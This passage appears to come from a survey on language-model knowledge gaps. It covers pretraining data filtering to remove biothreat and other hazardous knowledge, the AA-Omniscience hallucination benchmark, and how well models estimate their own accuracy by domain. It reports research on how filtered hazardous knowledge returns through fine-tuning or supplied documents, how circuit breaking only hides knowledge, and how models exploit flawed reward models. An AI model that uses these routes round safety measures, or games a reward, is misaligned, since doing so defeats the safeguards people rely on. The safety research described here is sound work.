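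Karpathy expects the gap to close. He thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that even writing could be scored by a panel of language models. In his view, nothing fundamental prevents models from learning to write elegant code, and laboratories "just haven't done it yet". Yin and colleagues' results give his view some support, because training with a reward model greatly improved conversation without reducing performance in mathematics. When they mixed mathematics and chat questions equally and scored both with the reward model, the trained model reached 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval.

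Laboratories already use reward models, however, and the gap remains. One likely reason is that reward models make mistakes. The longer a model trains against one, the more chances it has to find bad answers that score highly, whereas a proof checker stays reliable through almost any amount of training. A reward model also depends on accurate judgments of quality, which are slow to obtain in some fields. Someone can rate a chat reply in a moment, but finding out whether a legal strategy was sound can take years.

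Ng takes a position in between. He expects laboratories to keep adding domains one at a time and models to generalise a little beyond each, so that progress is rapid but many more years of work remain. The Surge AI experiment is the best evidence here that wider training environments help, though its gains were fairly small. The model also improved from 54.8% to 60.1% on τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves customers of businesses such as airlines and banks. Those customers are simulated as well, so the result doesn't resolve Lee's doubt about whether such skills would carry over to real ones.

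## Removing a hazardous domain from the training data

Developers sometimes use *pretraining data filtering* to create a gap in a model's knowledge on purpose. They remove documents on a chosen subject before training starts, usually because knowledge of the subject could help someone build a weapon. Filtering is also the cleanest test of whether data coverage causes competence across a whole domain, because researchers can train two models that differ in little except whether their training data covered the subject. Kandpal and colleagues had deleted only the documents relevant to a few hundred trivia questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, removed text on biological threats.

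### Matched models with and without the subject

The first stage of the filter is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers related to biological threats. A program searched about 410 million web documents for these terms and flagged the 8.42% that contained at least two. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The proportion of false alarms was probably higher in the real data, because about a third of the test documents were relevant, a far larger share than on the web.

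The second stage reduces false alarms. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores each document the list flags and keeps those that look safe. In the midtraining data, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and the two stages together removed 4.96%. Applying both stages to all the data would add less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total. They filtered all the data for one model with the list alone. For another, they filtered the web text with the list and the midtraining data with both stages, and replaced the removed midtraining documents with harmless scientific ones.

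To measure what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but tend to accompany dangerous knowledge. Three other models could answer at least half of these questions from the answer options alone, so the team dropped the 405 that all three had guessed correctly. The team also ran a completion version, which scores each possible answer separately so that the model can't compare the options. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version. The table shows accuracy in percent.

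| Test | Unfiltered | List only | List, plus classifier in midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Threat-related biology, completion | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

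Filtering reduced the models' scores to roughly chance on the completion test, but on the multiple-choice test they kept about half of their margin above chance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Knowledge of ordinary biology would also help a model rule out implausible options.

Scores on the other tests hardly fell. The two filtered models differ by seven points on LAMBADA, which has no obvious connection to biology, so a drop of one or two points on MMLU may have little to do with the missing documents.

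In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document, and the team removed those above a threshold. They trained pairs of models, one with the filter and one without, on equal numbers of documents. Filtering reduced accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, eliminating a third of the margin above chance. Scores for natural science, code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

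The smaller effect is hard to interpret because the two studies used different filters, questions and models, and Anthropic describes its model only as medium-sized. One likely reason for it is that O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored lower on this measure to begin with.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to its usefulness. Their most accurate classifier was a large model given written instructions. When they added it as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They had tested the classifiers on synthetic documents, which may not resemble real web pages closely enough.

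Companies reveal little about how they filter the training data for their products. OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. An outsider who finds a commercial model weak in virology therefore can't easily tell whether the data were scarce, the developer removed them, or later training taught the model to withhold answers.

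### Bigger models, wider gaps

Follow-up studies in 2026 found that filtering has a greater effect on larger models. The models in these studies came in many sizes, but all were smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole medical documents from the training data for some models and only the medical passages within documents for others. The largest model trained without medical passages predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored near chance on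 medical exam questions. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

In a study of protein models, those trained without viral proteins fell further behind on such proteins as the models grew, because extra capacity was much less useful where the relevant data were missing. These models learn to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained some models with viral proteins and some without, then compared each model's predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion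 parameters, the average correlation between predictions and measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 without viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both cases.

A model also loses less when the removed subject has more in common with the rest of the training data. Roland and colleagues divided two million synthetic children's stories into 48 topics and removed some of the topics. On stories about deadlines, a model trained without that topic still did as well as an unfiltered model 65% of the way through training. A story about a deadline uses much the same words and grammar as any other story, whereas medicine has many facts found nowhere else.

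Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that larger models might eventually reverse the trend by learning more from the few documents a filter misses. A small experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) shows why missed documents matter. It tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but the model's Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories slipped through.

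### Damage to neighbouring subjects

A filter strict enough to catch almost all hazardous material will also remove useful material. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly weakened the model in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they detected no such loss, but the model also kept most of its margin on hazardous questions.

Removing passages instead of whole documents is more precise. Rathi and Radford found that it could weaken a model's knowledge of medicine by the same amount with less damage to its knowledge of biology. Biology scores still fell slightly, while other sciences and the humanities were unaffected. Models can learn even from short passages. GPT-2, an earlier model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. However, even small increases in labelling errors made the filter much less effective.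 A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also somewhat weakens the model in other domains.

Protein data can be filtered much more precisely, because databases record which organism each protein comes from. Removing all viral proteins barely changed the models' ability to predict other sequences. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the models got worse mostly on those families. About three-quarters of the total drop in performance came from the retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Filtering could do little further harm on families that even the unfiltered models predicted badly.

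Text has no such labels, and a page on vaccines may also explain how a virus spreads. Shilov and colleagues therefore kept the documents and tried to control where the model stores what it learns from them. They reserved a small part of the network for biology and allowed articles labelled as biology to change only that part. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology for a given loss of other knowledge than filtering out only biology articles, or filtering out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science as well. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Labelling mistakes also weaken it less than they weaken filtering, because biology text that the classifier misses still tends to change mostly the reserved part.

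Filtering seems to work better on bodies of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Models trained without toxic text, for example, are sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without any special knowledge, but needs precise facts from a small set of documents to answer a technical question.

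### Bringing the knowledge back

Training a filtered model further on the missing subject restores the ability. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted such training more than ten times longer than models protected only by post-training. O'Brien and colleagues still call the amount of training needed modest in absolute terms, and think that finding good material may be the greater obstacle. For protein models, much of the relevant data is public. Maiwald and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost performance for tens of dollars of computing, although the cost rose with model size.

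This weakens filtering as a safeguard but strengthens the case that coverage causes competence, since the ability disappears when the data are removed and returns when they are restored. When O'Brien and colleagues instead continued training the filtered models on unrelated text, ordinary Wikipedia articles, the models gained no knowledge of biological threats. But the same training made that knowledge quickly resurface in an unfiltered model protected by *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking must therefore have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

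Documents in the prompt can also supply the knowledge that filtering removed. The team wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but easy with a particular scientific abstract. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read, so retrieval helps here as it did with rare trivia. Circuit breaking interfered with the models' use of the abstracts, which makes it a useful complement to filtering. No combination of safeguards in the study withstood both further training and supplied documents.

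### Whether a filtered model recognises the gap

No published study appears to have measured whether a filtered model's stated confidence falls along with its accuracy. The closest work is by Rathi and Radford, who fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal activity to see whether it could tell medical words from others. The classifier worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But filtered models were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Their internal activity may reflect that a text is unfamiliar without representing much of what it is about.

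Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical passages refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. These results show that a model can learn to decline questions in a missing domain when it has examples of which questions to decline, but not that it would recognize the gap without them.

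Before that training, filtered models answered medical questions. Many answers were repetitive or irrelevant, but some were fluent and wrong. One model generated the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Fluent errors don't show that the models were confident. The models were also small and generally wrote poorly about medicine. A larger model might produce more convincing errors or learn to respond "I don't know."

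Researchers could directly test whether the filtered models are as well calibrated inside the missing domain as outside it. This would be fairly easy because O'Brien and colleagues have released their models.

### Specialists who need the missing knowledge

Filtering also takes a tool away from people with good reasons to use it. Knowledge for making vaccines overlaps with knowledge for making biological weapons, so a filter aimed at weapons can hamper vaccine work. The usual reply is that developers can give different users different levels of access.

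A developer could offer the public a filtered model and train a second copy on the removed material for approved users. Rathi and Radford argue that this would be reasonably efficient, since the developer would not have to start from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping a single filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a restricted library, since the model can use documents it is given.

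Roland and colleagues built the different levels into one model by adding a small module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared network only some of the time. The developer can later switch the module off for most users and on for virologists. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, switching modules on or off gave results close to those of separately filtered models, and took one training run instead of five.

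These schemes are easiest to enforce when the developer runs the model on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, it can leave out the sensitive modules, but it can't stop someone from supplying documents or training the model further. Someone also has to decide who counts as a legitimate specialist, and a researcher at a little-known institution may struggle to qualify. For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data as well. Their results give some reason to expect this to help, because the models predicted a viral family's sequences well only after training on sequences from that family.

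## AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test scored by domain

Few developers publish what they put into their training data or filter out of it, so users usually have to test a commercial model to find out where it is weak. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) for this purpose. Its 6,000 factual questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Together these domains account for 44% of US wages.

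### Questions written by a machine

An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, then rewrote ambiguous ones and discarded those it could not fix. For example, one question asked about a case on remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases fit that description, so the agent specified one that the Privy Council decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation had last changed, because someone can know Python well without knowing that. People only reviewed and validated the results.

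Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. This could distort comparisons by penalizing the models whose mistakes helped determine which questions stayed. Relying on GPT-5 could have the opposite effect for OpenAI's models, since the wording may suit them.

The tested models answer without search or other tools. The prompt includes the topic, a request for just the answer, and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A second model grades each response against a reference answer. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, 24.8 million Btu per short ton is correct, 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as no attempt. The grading instructions are somewhat inconsistent. One example accepts 100.2 million when the reference is 100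 million, but another marks 28.1 million as only partly correct when the reference is 28 million.

Every question has a short, exact answer, which makes grading easy but narrows what the test measures. One example in the grading instructions asks which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case (Faulkner County). A model can hardly infer such facts from other knowledge, so it has to have memorised them. Lawyers can do excellent work without knowing them, so a model that knows many of them may still argue a case badly.

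### Three scores from the same answers

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *a* the number of abstentions. The three main scores are:

accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100(*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with an accuracy of 55.25% and a hallucination rate of 49.87%. The model therefore answered 3,315 of the 6,000 questions correctly and 1,339 (49.87% of the other 2,685) incorrectly. Its net score was 100 × (3,315 − 1,339)/6,000 = 32.9, which is rounded to 33 on the page.

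The hallucination rate leaves out every question that a model got right, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 50% even though it gave wrong answers to only 22% of all the questions. Knowing more doesn't lower the rate by itself, because correct answers are excluded from both the numerator and the denominator. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gives rates of 22% to 94% for 26 models, nevertheless interprets a low rate as a sign that a model either knows more or better recognises when it is unsure. The rate also doesn't penalise a model for declining questions it could have answered.

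Because a wrong answer loses one point, answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt does not mention this penalty, so a cautious model may abstain when it is 60% likely to be right, which lowers its expected score. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. The lowest answer rate among those models was 42%.

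### From 4.8 to 54

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus, at 39% against 36%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to get right, compared with 48% for Claude, according to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). GPT-5's net score was therefore about −10.

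The best score had reached 33 by March 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed GPT-6 Astra with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. All of these scores come from the original version of the test, so the improvement is mostly real. Some of it may come from the filtering, which kept questions that were hard for the models of 2025, because newer models have different gaps and weren't used to select the questions. Artificial Analysis had also published 600 of the questions, and some of these may have ended up in later training data, though they made up only a tenth of the test.

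In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, along with the 600 it had published. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and switched to a different grading model. Most models score lower on the new version, but Fable 5.1 went up from 43 to 46, perhaps because it had been losing points on the faulty questions. The company warns against comparing scores across versions, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 reflects both progress and the change of test.

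Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page on 1 November 2026 with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1 must have answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions incorrectly.

The page lists a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. If its accuracy is *x*%, then *x* − 0.11(100 − *x*) = 54, so it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. It gave a partly correct answer or none to the remaining third or so. Of the answers that were fully right or wrong, about one in four from Fable 5.1 were wrong, compared with about one in fourteen from Gemini 4 Carbon.

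Whether Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon is better depends on how much a wrong answer should count against a model. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 would then score about 57 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 56. With a three-point deduction, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. Artificial Analysis has no special reason to prefer a one-point deduction, and its composite index of model ability includes accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with twice as much weight on accuracy.

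### Knowing more and guessing less

A model's accuracy and its tendency to hold back instead of giving a wrong answer can change independently. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro (55.3% against 55.9%), but its net score was higher (33 against 16) because it gave fewer wrong answers (1,339 against 2,406).

Claude Fable 5.1 moved the other way. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy on the original test was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The gain from extra right answers and the loss from extra wrong ones were each about 1.8 points, so the net score stayed the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that Fable 5 had passed 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's results partly reflect that model's answers.

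Reasoning step by step before answering can affect the two properties in opposite directions. The March results list several models both with and without it:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, without reasoning | 29% | 90% | −35 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 38% | 51% | 6 |
| GLM-4.6, without reasoning | 21% | 66% | −32 |
| GLM-4.6, with reasoning | 27% | 95% | −42 |

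Both models recalled more when they reasoned, as Calderon and colleagues would predict. But GPT-5.1 also became much more likely to abstain, while GLM-4.6 almost stopped abstaining and scored worse than it had without reasoning.

A likely explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining but learns whether to admit ignorance mostly in post-training. A developer can therefore train a model to guess less when it doesn't know the answer, without teaching it any new facts.

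Model size affects the two differently as well. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate, as Li did with other questions, but that they did not consistently hallucinate less. The Qwen3.5 family makes a convenient comparison because all its models come from one developer. These are the March results, using the version with reasoning where the page lists two:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
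|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1% | 37% | −35 |
| 4 billion | 13% | 80% | −57 |
| 9 billion | 15% | 82% | −56 |
| 27 billion | 21% | 80% | −42 |
| 122 billion | 25% | 85% | −40 |
| 397 billion | 31% | 89% | −30 |

Accuracy rises with each step up in model size, and the hallucination rate, if anything, rises too. The smallest model answers almost no questions correctly, but it has a better net score than a model 150 times its size because it abstains more often. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

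A model with little knowledge can still be useful with a search tool if it tends to abstain rather than guess. In March, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 17%, compared with 22% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. But Haiku's hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 91% for gpt-oss-120B, so it would be much better at recognising when to look something up. Jackson and colleagues recommend models like Haiku for use with search tools.

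### Domains and programming languages

When AA-Omniscience launched, no model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models were uneven too. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Stanford HAI describes a similar pattern in later results, with some models doing well in technical fields such as software engineering and mathematics but less well elsewhere.

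Some of these differences may be due to chance. If the questions were spread evenly, each domain would have had 1,000, and a domain score for a model like Claude 4.1 Opus would have had a margin of error of about five points. The three leaders were within five points of one another overall, so a slightly different selection of questions could have changed who led a domain. Jackson and colleagues report that scores barely changed when they ran the test ten times, but every run used the same questions, so this only rules out randomness in the answers. Version 1.1 has half as many questions, so its scores are less precise. A model with Fable 5.1's overall results would have a margin of error of about seven points in an average domain and 19 in an average topic.

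Artificial Analysis publishes the domain results as a colour map, normalised separately for each domain so that the best model is green and the worst is red. A hospital can use the map to see which models did best on health questions. But the hospital can't use it to tell whether a model knows more about health than about law, because a model could be green in both and still get most of the law questions wrong.

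The company also breaks down the software-engineering questions by programming language and again colours the results from the best model to the worst within each language. This map can't show whether models' factual knowledge is weaker for rarer languages, because the best model for each language is green however low its score. One might expect such a gap, since models that did well in Python failed almost completely in Gleam and MoonBit.

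Publishing the raw scores would only partly solve the problem. The agent wrote different questions for each domain, and the difficulty filter may have been stricter in some domains than in others, so a low score in law could mean the law questions were harder. The domains are also narrower than their names suggest, because all the questions are in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries such as the United States and Britain. A good score in law is therefore little evidence that a model knows Lithuanian law.

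The test does not measure how well a model's training data cover each domain, so its results can't show why scores differ. Grok 4 may have led in health because it trained on more medical text or because it abstained more sensibly on medical questions. Its size, which Elon Musk has put at 3 trillion parameters, could also have helped, but size would not explain why it led in health and not in law.

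If a model's training data are public, researchers can look directly for the cause of its weak domains. The March results include one such model, Olmo 3.1 32B Think from the Allen Institute, which had an accuracy of 14%. A researcher could count the documents in its training data that are relevant to each question, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia, and check whether the model is weakest in the domains its data cover least. Outsiders would have to use a public sample of the questions, because Artificial Analysis keeps most of them private to prevent developers from training on them. Jackson and colleagues consider the original sample of 600 questions too small for reliable results in any one domain.

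## Models asked to rate themselves domain by domain

Testing a model in every domain takes thousands of questions, so a user might instead ask the model where it is weak. The user might want either of two kinds of *self-assessment*, the model's confidence in a single answer or a profile of how often it is right in each domain, such as 90% in contract law and 60% in tax law.

A model can be good at estimating its accuracy in a domain but bad at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose a model correctly estimates its accuracy in tax law at 60%, then attaches 60% confidence to every tax answer. The user can't tell which answers to check. Another model with the same accuracy might attach 95% confidence to its right answers and 85% to its wrong ones. Its user can sort the right answers from the wrong ones, but would badly overestimate how accurate the model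 is on tax law.

### Predicting "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models can learn to predict whether they will get a question right. They had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times, gave it an extra output for its chance of being right, and trained it on the results. If 20 of the 30 attempts were right, training pushed the estimate towards two-thirds. On new trivia questions, the estimates of the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, closely matched how often it was right.

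The team then tried the same predictor on other kinds of tasks. The table gives a ranking score, the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher estimate than one it usually can't. Random estimates would score 0.5.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
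| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia therefore helped everywhere, but outside arithmetic the predictor ranked new kinds of question much better once its training covered more kinds of task, even for the school mathematics problems, which were in neither training set. The overall level of the estimates carried over less well than the ranking. On the last-word task, the trivia-trained predictor gave low estimates to nearly everything, and its average squared error was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50%" every time.

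A predictor like this might simply recognise hard questions, without containing any information about the particular model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data on trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average estimate was 46–48% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only the other got right. The difference of about six points shows that the estimates contained some information about the model's own gaps, but its small size suggests that the predictor had mostly learned which questions are hard in general.

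The estimates also changed sensibly when the prompt included new information. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on Idaho's hall of fame. The team had never trained the predictor on questions with articles attached.

### A score for the whole profile

In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer multiple-choice questions in 20 school and professional subjects from the MMLU test, ranging from abstract algebra to business ethics. Each model completed 50 sessions of 50 questions and separately estimated its accuracy in each subject without seeing any record of the sessions.

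The profile score compares these estimates with the actual results:

profile score = 1 − average of |estimated accuracy − actual accuracy|

The average is over the subjects. Take three invented domains in which a model is really right 90%, 80% and 40% of the time. These are the scores of four possible profiles:

| Profile | Law | Chemistry | Logic | Profile score | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
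| Optimistic | 80% | 80% | 70% | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Much too modest | 50% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Always 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The optimistic profile is wrong by 10, 0 and 30 points, an average of 13.3, which gives it a score of 0.87. The modest profile is 40 points too low in every domain and scores worse than a constant guess of 50%. But because its error is the same in every domain, it still correctly shows which one needs checking.

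The *shape error* in the last column is meant to catch this. It subtracts each profile's own average before comparing:

shape error = average of |(estimate − mean estimate) − (actual − mean actual)|

The modest profile has the right shape, so its shape error is zero. Every constant profile has the same shape error, 0.20 here, because it contains no information about differences between domains.

### Right level, wrong shape

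Without any help, 14 of the 18 models scored higher than they would have by always guessing 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.858, against 0.570 for the constant guess. Three of the four that did worse were small models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral overestimated its accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points, and Qwen2.5 by 25.

The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored only 0.316. It answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, the same as GPT-5.5, but its estimates averaged about 25%. Its shape error was 0.103, compared with 0.106 for GPT-5.5, so it was no worse at telling its stronger subjects from its weaker ones.

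This modesty doesn't seem to be fixed. On ten categories from MMLU-Pro, a harder test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimates and actual accuracy both averaged 86%, and its profile score was 0.931, compared with 0.888 for GPT-5.5. A self-assessment that can shift by 60 points between two lists of academic subjects is a poor basis for decisions about the model.

Beating a constant 50% is also easy for a model that is right 90% of the time, because any high estimate will do it. A fairer baseline uses the model's true average accuracy as the estimate for every subject. For GPT-5.5, this baseline, computed for each session from perfect feedback, would have scored 0.885, slightly more than the model's own 20 separate estimates. That is still well below 1, partly because each session has only two or three questions per subject, which makes the "actual" accuracies very noisy.

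Combining all 50 sessions removes much of this noise. In the combined results, the models' own profiles had a larger shape error than a flat line for 12 of the 18 models, a smaller error for five, and the same error for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For most models, then, assuming no differences between subjects would have been more accurate than relying on the differences in the model's self-ratings.

This doesn't prove that those models know nothing about their weak subjects. Suppose a model is 5 points above its average in one subject and 5 below in another, but estimates the differences at 20 points each way. It has put the subjects in the right order, but its shape error is three times that of a flat line. It is easy to exaggerate here because the strongest models' accuracy in a typical subject is only about five points from their own average. All 20 subjects are in English and have plenty of textbooks.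 A profile covering Python and Gleam, or German and Guarani, would contain far larger differences, and models might predict those better.

The estimates can also look wrong when the test is flawed. On a word-sorting task from another benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated 80% and scored zero out of 15. The scoring program looked for an exact string in the response, so it may have rejected lists that were correctly sorted but punctuated differently.

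### Learning a profile from users' reactions

A deployed model might do better by tracking how users react to its answers. Yin, Liang and colleagues simulated this by having a language model play a user who knew three of the 20 subjects. They told this user to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones in those three subjects. In the others, the user mostly accepted the answer or asked a follow-up question. Fixed rules then marked each reaction as positive, negative or unclear.

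Several statistical methods turned the marks into profiles. Most worked subject by subject, and some of those also estimated how reliable the user was. The simplest assigned the average of all the marks to every subject. Within single sessions, this flat average had the highest profile score for 14 of the 18 models. For GPT-5.5 it scored 0.800, while the subject-by-subject methods scored between 0.601 and 0.612.

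This happened because there was so little feedback. The rules detected a clear reaction to 86% of GPT-5.5's answers in the user's three subjects but to only 1.6% of the rest, or about eight marks per session. A subject with no marks kept a default estimate of 50%, which is far too low for a model that is right 93% of the time. The flat average applied its eight marks to all 20 subjects and was roughly right in each. Three of the four models for which the flat average did worse have accuracies between 42% and 61%, so the default added little error for them.

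The rules for reading reactions also affected the result. They missed phrases such as "that was accurate", and a sample check suggested that they found only 22% of the clear reactions. When the team widened the rules, the flat average still led, but for 11 models instead of 14. If every answer were marked correctly, counting the marks in each subject would give the actual accuracies by definition.

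The models could also read the history of questions and reactions and revise their own profiles. After revising, 15 of the 18 models did worse. GLM-5 dropped from 0.904 to 0.568, perhaps because it treated unclear reactions as negative. Qwen3.6-Plus was one of the three that improved, rising from 0.719 to 0.821.

The problem was mostly the feedback, at least for strong models. When GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro received a history with every answer correctly marked, their profiles scored 0.989 and 0.995, though the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's scored only 0.835. All 18 models repeated their accuracies perfectly when the prompt listed them.

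A profile that accurately describes a model's results on past questions may still be a poor predictor of its results on future ones. In six further test runs with tool-using models, the team used the first four questions in each subject to predict results on the next four. Separate predictions for each subject beat a single average in only two of the six runs, and the models' unaided estimates beat the average in one. Four questions per subject is a very small sample, so these results are stronger evidence about how much testing a profile needs than about whether profiles are useful.

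### Whether confidence is less useful in some domains

Even a model that can't accurately rate its strengths and weaknesses by domain could warn users about likely errors if its confidence in individual answers separated right from wrong equally well in every domain. Evidence on whether models can do this is conflicting.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average probability of an answer's tokens as the measure of confidence. The study asks how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once one knows the confidence. Zero means that confidence is useless, and 1 means that it settles the matter. The results for trivia questions, in four of the six domains, were:

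| Domain | Llama 3, base version | Llama 3, chat version | Gemma 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | 0.331 | 0.345 | 0.275 | 0.303 |
| Arts and literature | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.191 | 0.213 |
| Geography | 0.284 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.184 |
| Science and technology | 0.256 | 0.140 | 0.079 | 0.148 |

All four models' confidence was least informative about science and technology. The gap was large for Gemma 2, whose confidence was more than three times as informative about pop culture, and fairly small for the base version of Llama 3.

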